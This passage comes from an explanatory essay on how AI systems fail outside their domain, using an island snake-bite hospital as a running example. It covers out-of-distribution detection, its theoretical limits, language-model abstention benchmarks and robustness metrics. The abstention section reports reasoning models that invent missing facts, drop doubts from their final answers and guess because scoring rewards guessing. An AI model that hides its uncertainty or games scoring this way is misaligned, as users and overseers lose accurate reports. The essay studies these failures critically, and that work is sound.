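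|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 10.0% | 11,000 |
| 95% | 80% | 11.4% | 12,200 |
| 80% | 90% | 13.1% | 14,100 |
| 60% | 100% | 16.4% | 18,000 |

Coverage is unchanged, so a manager who monitored only how often the program refused would not notice anything wrong. At the old threshold, risk has risen from 2.5% to 11.4%. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because half the foreign vipers are in the most confident group. Referring all 1,100 cases would cost 11,000, so the program now saves the hospital nothing at any threshold.

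The reject rule is still correct here, but the program supplies the wrong p. For a foreign viper, the true p is 0, but the program calculates 0.99. The hospital therefore needs another way to tell that the snake is foreign.

### Ways of detecting the edge

With a rule base, the simplest method is to write the limits of the domain as conditions that must hold before any other rule applies. The hospital could require the nurse to confirm that the snake was caught in the wild on the island and did not arrive in cargo. Such conditions are easy to read and check, and they would have stopped the system in the dock worker's case. They also work for learned systems. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, mentions restricting self-driving cars to sunny, dry places. But the designers have to foresee every way a case might fall outside the domain, and a condition about cargo would miss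 an escaped pet snake.

Learned systems more often use a deviation score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide the common scores into two families. One uses the model's features, usually through the Mahalanobis distance. In the version they describe, engineers give each class its own centre and measure the distance to the nearest one, so a foreign snake that falls between the local species can still get a high score. The other family uses the model's output. Its simplest score is the highest probability the model gives to any class, and a low value suggests that the input is foreign. Despite many attempts to improve on it, this score remains one of the best performers on standard tests.

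A further method is to train several models and see whether they disagree. This can separate two cases that look identical in a single model's percentages. Suppose ten models each examine two photographs, and for both photographs the average prediction is 50% for one local viper and 50% for the other. For the first photograph, every model gives 50% to each. For the second, five models are certain of one species and five are certain of the other. The standard way to measure the difference is with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for a certainty:

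entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement

For the first photograph this is 1 = 1 + 0, and for the second, 1 = 0 + 1. The models all give uncertain predictions for the first photograph, perhaps because it is blurred. Their predictions for the second conflict because the training data did not determine how to classify such a snake, which is a reason to call the specialist.

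But the models can also agree and be wrong, especially if they all learned from the same photographs. Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes this worse. With unlimited photographs of local snakes, the models would no longer disagree, but foreign snakes would still exist. In a test with three classes (aircraft, dogs and trucks), a method based on this kind of uncertainty got worse at detecting foreign images as the training set grew.

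### Limits in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a method that trains only on familiar cases can be guaranteed to detect foreign ones. In their setting, an unknown share of the cases the program meets in use is foreign, and the program must classify the familiar cases correctly and flag the others. The problem is learnable if a single method, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and foreign cases under consideration.

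They proved that this is impossible if any combination is allowed, because local and foreign cases can overlap. Suppose a tenth of local snakes and a tenth of foreign ones look exactly alike in photographs, and the rest are easy to tell apart. Let α be the proportion of snakes that are foreign. The program's overall error rate is 0.1 × α if it accepts the lookalikes as local and 0.1 × (1 − α) if it flags them, so accepting is better only when foreign snakes are in the minority. The training photographs contain only local snakes, so they carry no information about α, and no method can learn from them which policy to adopt.

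Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar cases + α × lowest error on foreign cases

In the example, the right-hand side is 0, because a program given only local snakes could accept everything, and one given only foreign snakes could flag everything. The left-hand side is 0.1 times the smaller of α and 1 − α, which reaches 0.05 when half the snakes are foreign. The condition fails, so the problem is not learnable.

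Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. In ordinary classification, engineers can normally guarantee learning by limiting the complexity of the program's decision rule. Fang and colleagues showed that this limit is not enough for detection if the rule can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For a standard type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this requirement because they have a finite number of pixels and colours, but so many photographs are possible that the guarantee means little in practice.

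These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of foreign case, but they do not show that the hospital's detector will fail. The same work gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when foreign images clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found similar limits for programs that only have to rank cases by how foreign they seem, and concluded that engineers should expect to need different methods in different settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory very pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. Under their weaker definition, which does not require the same guarantee uniformly across all cases, several,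 but not all, of the negative results become positive.

According to the theory, a snake-identification system therefore has the best chance of recognising that a teapot is outside its domain, and the worst chance with a foreign viper. A teapot is easy to detect because it looks nothing like a snake, but for the same reason a doctor would not need the warning.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

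Li and colleagues make the more basic criticism that neither feature-based nor output-based scores measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They argue that a feature-based score shows whether the input's features are far from those in training, while an output-based score shows whether the model is uncertain which of its labels to assign.

A classifier learns only the differences it needs to separate its training classes. If it is trained to tell cats from dogs, it may learn about ears and snouts, and an aircraft that happens to match those features can get a confident label. The researchers trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, so the features of the two overlapped heavily. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign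 image scores as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

Output-based scores can misjudge both familiar and foreign inputs. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the model's low confidence in any one label is appropriate. When the researchers used the scores to separate these familiar images from foreign ones, AUROC was only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, received confidence levels very similar to those for familiar images.

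Across 14 image models, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, over 60% of the foreign images passed too. If a detector with these rates screened 1,000 local snakes and 10 foreign ones at the hospital, it would flag 50 local snakes and at most about 4 foreign ones. It would miss most of the foreign snakes, and over nine tenths of its warnings would be false alarms, so the doctor would probably learn to ignore them.

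The obvious repairs did not solve the problem:

- Combining the two kinds of score helped on some collections but gave no consistent advantage.
- Training a model to be uncertain about a set of foreign images improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that the model should still have been able to classify.
- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled those in use. A model that used cups and skyscrapers as its foreign examples could detect bottles and cans, but not hamsters, which were closer to one of its familiar classes, porcupines.
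- Larger models learned more features that distinguish foreign images, but slowly. In the largest, which had learned from images on an internet scale, some foreign images still overlapped with familiar ones so much that no feature-based score could have separated them.

The criticism is strong against these detectors, but unfamiliar input is not the same as input beyond the system's competence. The program may easily identify a local viper photographed on a red carpet, even if the photo is unlike anything in the training set. It may be unable to name a foreign viper that looks exactly like a local one, and the reject rule needs a warning only in this second case.

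One of Li and colleagues' tests may illustrate this. They used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test material. When they gave it sentences from a different collection, SNLI, over 95% passed as familiar. But SNLI involves the same three judgments as the original collection, so the model may have been confident because it could do the task. A detector that flagged every SNLI sentence would have scored perfectly on the test but made the system less useful.

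The researchers themselves warn that engineers must choose between detecting a shift and coping with it. They observe that designers work to keep a model's answers the same under minor changes, such as a noisier camera, and so cannot use those answers to detect such changes.

### Language models that decline to answer

Language models can abstain in words, so they don't need a separate detector to warn the user. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models abstain when they should, using 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog without mentioning its weight, which the dose depends on. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted the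 information before the final question.

One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, using another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human raters 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions that omitted details about the patient. Within the Llama family, a model with 405 billion parameters was hardly better than one with 8 billion.

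Further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, where their accuracy on answerable problems had improved. They often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out, so part of the problem was in reporting. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not report the difference. Instructions describing when to abstain improved abstention in the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, without making them refuse many more answerable questions.

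Nobody could answer these questions as asked, so they do not directly test whether a model can detect the limits of its own knowledge. A model might learn to detect when a question leaves out a necessary weight and still make up facts about an obscure snake.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such inventions partly to how developers score models. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guessing is sensible on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has no chance. They examined ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit.

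They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. With a target of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and the expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only when p exceeds 0.9, so the scheme applies the reject rule to exam scoring. Stating the target also makes the behaviour testable, because a model should abstain more often at 0.9 than at 0.5, and a larger share of the answers it gives should be correct. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) already penalises wrong guesses relative to abstentions. It uses 6,000 questions, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes as covering six fields, including health and law.

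The effect of better scoring on models depends on whether developers also use it in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a leaderboard affects training directly only when developers also train on the test. They do this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a model gets no reward for a response without a matching number. That would help to explain why reasoning models abstain less. Training can also encourage abstention. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) rewards a model for keeping an answer when its repeated attempts agree and discarding it when they do not. This method balanced answering and abstaining better than earlier ones, including on unfamiliar question sets, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

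Results from 2026 suggest that some models have become much more willing to abstain, but not always in the right cases. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B, the best performer overall, declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered. However, it answered just 48% of the questions in the second group correctly, so it gave wrong answers to up to 46% of them.

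*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When one of the choices was correct, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. The Gemini models abstained in about 6% of responses, the Claude models in 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%. The researchers then replaced the correct choice with another wrong one, so the only right response was to abstain. Abstention rates rose by at most 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

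Even Astra therefore chose a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when no right one was available, and Sol did so at least 89% of the time. Removing the right answer should have little effect on a model that could not identify it, so a small increase is not surprising on questions that were hard for the model. But Sol had almost always claimed to know the answer. The models seem to differ more in how readily they answer overall than in how well they recognise which questions they can answer. A hospital that replaced Sol with Astra would get far more referrals and would still need to check whether they were for the right patients.

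### The car without a steering wheel

All of this assumes that someone can take over. Lohn objects that many systems have no such person. A car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger must either swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar the input. The same is true of military systems that have lost contact with their operators and programs that defend computer networks too quickly for a person to intervene. Detection is useful in today's driver-assistance systems because the driver can take control, but Lohn expects it to become less useful as cars become more automated.

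One reply is that stopping can mean switching to a simpler, safer action. Lohn accepts that some systems have a safe mode, and that a camera system might switch to radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, when it detects an unfamiliar scene. The reject rule still applies, with R as the loss from taking the simpler action.

Suppose a car's camera cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a solid object ahead. Continuing does no harm if the object is a bag and 1,000 units of harm if it is solid. Slowing down does 20 units in either case, so the car should continue only if the probability of a bag is above 0.98. But if the road is icy and a lorry is close behind, slowing down might do 300 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 0.7. A simpler action such as slowing down is a good substitute for a referral only while it does little harm, and the car has to estimate that harm too,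 possibly with the same unreliable camera.

The backup can also fail for the same reason as the main system. Heavy snow may impair the lidar as well as the camera, and Lohn notes that the benefit of handing over depends on how independent the components are and how often the system has to hand over. A car that must choose between swerving and staying on course may have no simpler action available. He concludes that in such cases whoever certifies the system has to estimate how well it will perform outside its domain, because detecting that an input is foreign is not enough.

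## How the decline in competence can be measured

Anyone who certifies a system for use outside its domain needs to know how quickly its performance falls there. A competence curve plots expected performance against distance from the domain:

C(d) = average score over all cases at distance d

Testers can measure the decline by collecting cases at several distances from the system's domain and averaging its scores at each distance. The average drops sharply just outside the domain if the system is brittle, and falls gradually if it degrades gracefully. But the pattern also depends on how the testers measure distance, how they score answers and what baseline they use, so the same system can look brittle in one test and graceful in another.

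### Measuring distance

Testers can damage ordinary cases by controlled amounts to get cases at known distances from the system's domain. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, including fog, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Testers already know the right answers for the damaged cases and can produce as many as they need.

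The units are arbitrary, though. In one of his tests, Lohn covered part of each photograph with a square, which he widened in equal steps up to 150 pixels. A square half that wide covers only a quarter of the area that the largest one does. If accuracy fell in exact proportion to the area covered, the first half of the steps would therefore cause only a quarter of the loss. Lohn warned that the curve would then seem to steepen only because of the choice of axis.

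Statistical distances do not require anyone to damage the cases. The Mahalanobis distance, which TrustMix uses, applies to a single case. To compare whole collections, testers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of cases of type x in use, and Q(x) is their share in training. Suppose the harmless mimic makes up 5% of the broad-headed snakes in the island hospital's training data, and a wet year raises its share to 20%. The divergence is 0.2 × log₂(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 × log₂(0.80/0.95), or about 0.20 bits. But a single foreign species makes the divergence infinite, however rare it is and however well the program handles it, because its share in training was zero.

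If testers calculate distance from a network's own features, two networks can place the same photograph at different distances. Their curves then have different horizontal axes, so a fair comparison needs a separate network to measure distance for both. Still, larger distances tend to go with worse predictions, as Ziomek and colleagues found across the tasks they considered.

Experts can instead sort cases into levels by judgment. Lohn suggests five, from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD" (out of distribution). For the island hospital, these might be local snakes, local snakes photographed with a new camera, snakes from a neighbouring island, vipers from another continent, and animals that are not snakes. Doctors can define these levels before anyone has collected foreign photographs. However, the levels are ordered without fixed spacing, so the slope of the decline between any two is partly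 a convention.

### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

Testers who know little about a system's training may be tempted to use difficulty in place of distance. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

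A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. The method estimates ability and difficulty together from the results of many models, so a question that strong models fail counts as harder than one that only weak models fail.

A familiar case can still be difficult, such as a blurred photograph of a local viper. A clear photograph of a foreign viper may be unfamiliar but easy if the program only has to decide whether the snake is a viper.

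Confusing difficulty with unfamiliarity can make a system look brittle when it is not. Suppose a program recognises vipers with 95% accuracy in clear photographs and 60% in blurred ones. At its own hospital, a tenth of the photographs are blurred, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A hospital on another island has older cameras, and half of its photographs are blurred. Accuracy there would be 77.5% even if the program handled that island's snakes just as well. To test whether unfamiliarity reduces accuracy, testers should compare the two hospitals' results separately for clear and blurred photographs.

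Estimating difficulty from similar systems can cause the opposite mistake. If engineers trained every program in the comparison on the same island's snakes, all of them may fail on foreign vipers, and the method will classify those photographs as difficult. Matching cases by difficulty would then remove the effect the testers want to measure. Estimating difficulty from people who know the foreign snakes would be better.

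Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took a similar precaution. They concentrated on test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and cited evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set. A model's lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 probably doesn't mean, then, that the photographs are harder for everyone. Corruption tests measure a mixture of difficulty and unfamiliarity, because corruptions such as heavy fog remove information that nobody can recover.

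### Scores and baselines

The choice of score can make the same decline look steep or slight. For example, a program might identify 95% of local snakes correctly and refer every foreign one to a specialist. If testers count a referral as a wrong answer, its accuracy falls from 95% on local snakes to zero on foreign ones. If they use the earlier penalties of 100 for an error and 10 for a referral, its average penalty rises only from 5 to 10 per case. The average penalty is more relevant to the hospital, provided that a specialist is available. Whether testers score the species or only the family can change the curve just as much.

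The simplest baseline is chance. A program that guesses at random among twenty equally common species is right 5% of the time, so 10% accuracy is barely better than guessing. A generalist system is a more useful baseline for deciding when to fall back, because the specialist should hand over where its accuracy drops below the generalist's.

A human expert outside their field is the right baseline for testing Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that people decline more gently than programs. Comparison with people can considerably change how a program's decline is interpreted. Lohn reports that the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 got 7.94% of words wrong for American and Canadian accents and 22.89% for Indian accents, while people's error rate on the same recordings rose from 4.85% to 22.15%. The program's disadvantage therefore shrank from about three percentage points to less than one.

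### Summarising a curve

Suppose testers score two systems, here called Plateau and Ramp, inside their domain and at four distances outside it.

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau's accuracy (%) | 95 | 95 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Ramp's accuracy (%) | 95 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Several numbers can summarise these curves:

| Summary | Calculation | Plateau | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
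| Average outside the domain | Mean of the scores at distances 1 to 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Largest single-step drop | Biggest fall between neighbouring distances | 50 | 25 |
| Average slope | Total fall divided by the number of steps | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Area under the curve | Sum of the average heights of the four steps | 202.5 | 202.5 |
| Half-competence distance | Where straight lines between the points reach 47.5 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
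| Remaining floor | Lowest score | 10 | 10 |

Only the largest drop clearly separates the two systems. The average slope uses just the end points, and the area adds up the scores regardless of their order. A report that gave only averages would make the systems look equally graceful.

However, the largest drop depends heavily on how the tests are spaced. If the testers had skipped distances 1 and 3, Plateau's scores would be 95, 45 and 10, and Ramp's would be 95, 50 and 10. Their largest drops would then be almost the same, at 50 and 45 points. Testers who find a large drop should therefore add cases within the interval where it occurs to see whether the fall is sudden.

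Measuring the decline requires enough cases at each distance from the system's domain. With 100 cases per distance, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The largest measured drop is especially prone to exaggeration, because the biggest of several noisy differences tends to be one that chance has inflated.

At distance 1, Plateau is right 95% of the time and Ramp only 70%. Plateau would therefore be the better choice for a hospital whose unfamiliar cases were nearly all at that distance, even though Ramp has the smaller drop.

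### Calibration at each distance

Accuracy alone cannot reveal silent failures. The table shows by how many percentage points each system's confidence exceeds its accuracy, assuming both systems state 90% confidence for every answer.

| Distance | Plateau's excess confidence | Ramp's excess confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | −5 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |

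Ramp's accuracy falls gradually, but its user gets no more warning than Plateau's. Since the confidence never changes, no confidence threshold for abstaining can separate correct answers from wrong ones.

A calibration figure for all cases together can miss this completely. The usual measure, expected calibration error, puts answers into groups with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

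Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are inside the domain and 25 are at each of the four distances outside it. Both systems are right in 89.5% of cases. All their answers fall into one group at 90% confidence, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 percentage points. Each system looks almost perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong in nine out of ten cases at distance 4.

Dymond also mentions the Brier score and the E99 error. In a simple version, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For both systems it is 0.05 inside the domain and 0.73 at distance 4, so it detects the problem when calculated separately for each distance. The E99 error is the error rate among answers given with 99% certainty. It is useful for finding extreme overconfidence, but it can't be calculated for these systems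 because neither gives any such answers.

If Ramp's confidence fell with its accuracy, from 95% to 70% and eventually to 10%, the excess of confidence over accuracy would be zero at every distance from its domain. A doctor could then act on its confident answers and refer the rest. Testers should therefore plot confidence beside accuracy on every competence curve.

### Corruption error

Published tests often compress the whole curve into one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption error adds up a network's error rates over the five severities of one corruption, and divides by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. For network f, corruption c and severity s:

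CE = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions, such as fog, do more damage than others. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the mCE. Relative corruption error subtracts the error on clean photographs first, so that it measures only the decline:

relative CE = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

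An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. The error rate under corruption is the same at all five severities.

| Network | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (invented figures) | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Steady network | 40% | 50% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Accurate network | 10% | 45% | 56.3% | 87.5% |

The accurate network has the lower corruption error because it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. But its error rate rises by 35 points, compared with 10 for the steady network.

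Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%. But ResNet-50's mean relative corruption error was 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed and that the lower corruption error came mostly from better overall accuracy. Some larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a mean relative corruption error of 80.1%.

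Relative corruption error is slightly biased against accurate networks, because their accuracy can fall further. AlexNet's could fall by at most 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1. A more important limitation for judging brittleness is that both measures add up the errors and ignore their order. If distances 1 to 4 were severities, Plateau's error rates would be 5%, 55%, 90% and 90%, and Ramp's would be 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both sets add up to 240, and both systems have a clean error rate of 5%, so their scores would be identical.

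Training on the test corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged, can also produce a good score because it brings those corruptions inside the network's domain. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), newer collections include corruptions that look different from the originals and corruptions made more realistic with 3D geometry.

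### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether a network was unusually robust or just more accurate in general. They give an example of two models whose accuracy falls between ordinary and shifted data, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5.

They tested 204 ImageNet models and found that a model's accuracy on ordinary images was a good predictor of its accuracy on shifted ones. They fitted a baseline, β, to standard models and defined effective robustness as the difference from it:

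ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline is a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)], so that:

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

With w = 1 and b = −0.7, chosen for illustration, the baseline predicts 66.5% for the model that started at 80% and 81.7% for the one that started at 90%. Their effective robustness is therefore +8.5 and −5.7 points.

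A technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making a model worse, if it lowers ordinary accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change the technique causes in accuracy on shifted data. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for one common network design was −8.5 points, which means the training lowered that design's accuracy on those frames on average.

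An effective robustness of zero only means a model declines as much as its peers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that most ImageNet models of the time lost about 12 points on one such shift. Another option is to report the share of accuracy that remains, which is 94% for Taori and colleagues' first model and 84% for their second. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that ImageNet-trained models typically kept less than half of their accuracy on shifted data.

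Later work found that effective robustness depends heavily on which test counts as ordinary. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, had seemed much more robust than ImageNet models. But the comparisons used ImageNet as the ordinary test for both groups, and it matched only the ImageNet models' training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that switching to a test drawn from the CLIP models' training data could reverse the conclusion.

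One solution is to predict accuracy on shifted data from two ordinary tests, one for each group's training data. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. LAION is a collection of captioned images.

| Training data | Using one ordinary test | Using two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage disappeared, but some LAION models kept an average advantage of 4.68 points. Researchers had further trained these models on ImageNet and then blended them with their earlier versions. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because a blended model's training distribution is unclear.

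Effective robustness depends more on the composition of the training data than on its quantity. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* reports that changing only the size of a training set does not affect effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that changing which images a CLIP model was trained on altered its effective robustness on sketches and other stylised pictures, but barely affected it on natural images.

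The fitted line can also predict poorly. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that it did so for low-accuracy models on three ImageNet shifts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features could reverse the relationship, so that models more accurate on ordinary data were less accurate on shifted data. Testers should check the fit before using the measure, particularly for systems with low accuracy.

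### Matching requirements to levels

A user cares most about performance at the distances where cases will occur. Lohn proposes that certifiers estimate how often a system will meet each of his five levels and set a required performance for each. They could then test the system with real cases, or with artificial ones where real cases are scarce.

Suppose the hospital will accept at most 10 wrong answers per 100 cases and divides this allowance among the levels. Each level's allowance divided by its share of cases is the highest acceptable error rate for that level. The figures are invented, and Plateau's and Ramp's five scores are assigned to the five levels.

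| Level | Share of cases | Errors allowed per 100 cases overall | Highest error rate allowed | Plateau | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90% | 5 | 5.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Near | 6% | 2 | 33% | 5% | 30% |
| Somewhat outside | 2% | 1 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Far | 1% | 1 | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Very far | 1% | 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Plateau would make 7.7 errors per 100 cases and Ramp 8.9, so both meet the overall limit. But Plateau fails the requirement for cases somewhat outside the domain, while Ramp meets them all. The hospital has to decide whether it wants the fewest errors overall or a limit on how bad performance can get at any level.

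The result also depends on the estimated frequencies. If far cases made up 6% of the total and near cases 1%, Plateau would make about 12.0 errors per 100 cases and Ramp 10.9. Ramp would then be better overall, although both would exceed the limit. Frequencies are hardest to estimate for the rarest levels, which the hospital may never have encountered.

The table allows a 100% error rate for far cases because they are so rare, but the dock worker's viper bite is one of them. The hospital would need to give extra weight to errors that could kill someone, or set a minimum standard for every level regardless of frequency.

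Sun and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks mathematically. A benchmark's score is an average of performance at different difficulties, weighted by the number of questions at each. If these weights differ from those in actual use, the benchmark can rank two models in the wrong order. They prove that spreading questions equally over all difficulties is the safest default for testers who don't know at which difficulties two models differ. Applied to distance, that result would justify comparing Plateau and Ramp by their plain averages only if the hospital knew nothing about its future patients.

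They also looked for gaps in difficulty, and in 8 of the 25 benchmarks they found at least one that covered a tenth or more of the full range. They proved that if a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, however many times testers repeat the test. Gaps in distance cause the same problem. If the hospital tests the system on local snakes and on vipers from another continent but on nothing in between, it cannot tell where performance collapses between them.

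### Many directions and unknown training data

A competence curve plots performance against a single measure of distance from the domain, but cases can differ from the domain in many ways. No single distance would have predicted the differences found in Lohn's experiments. The networks VGG-16 and VGG-19 were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, while Inception and Xception were more robust to noise. All five networks did worse with many small patches on an image than with one large square, even when both covered about the same area.

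Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. A good score on images with artificial fog and blur is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle photographs from a new place.

Averaging over different kinds of change can also make a brittle system look graceful. Suppose a program faces four kinds of change, and for each kind its accuracy drops from 95% to 10% in one step. If the drops occur at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average accuracy at distances 0 to 4 is 95%, 74%, 53%, 31% and 10%. This is almost exactly Ramp's curve, although the program fails suddenly under every kind of change. Testers should plot a separate curve for each kind before they combine them.

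For many current systems, testers do not know where the domain ends. Shi and colleagues' method requires full knowledge of the training data, which developers of large models often keep private. Shi and colleagues also warn that a test set meant to fall outside the training distribution may fall within it if the model was trained on a vast collection of data. Lohn notes that Deep Speech 2 may have been trained on the kind of Indian accents in its test, in which case those recordings were familiar.

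Outsiders can try to detect whether a model has seen particular material, but the methods are unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that they were right just over 60% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A practical alternative is to collect new cases after the model's training has ended. The model cannot have seen those exact cases, but it may still have seen many like them.

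### The test set-up

The score also depends on the software around a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model must work out without instructions. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

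With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The headline scores used different reasoning settings, but the harness made a large difference at every setting. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

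OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

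OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to use those products, although OpenAI also benefits from the higher scores. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. Either choice is defensible, as long as the scores being compared come from the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

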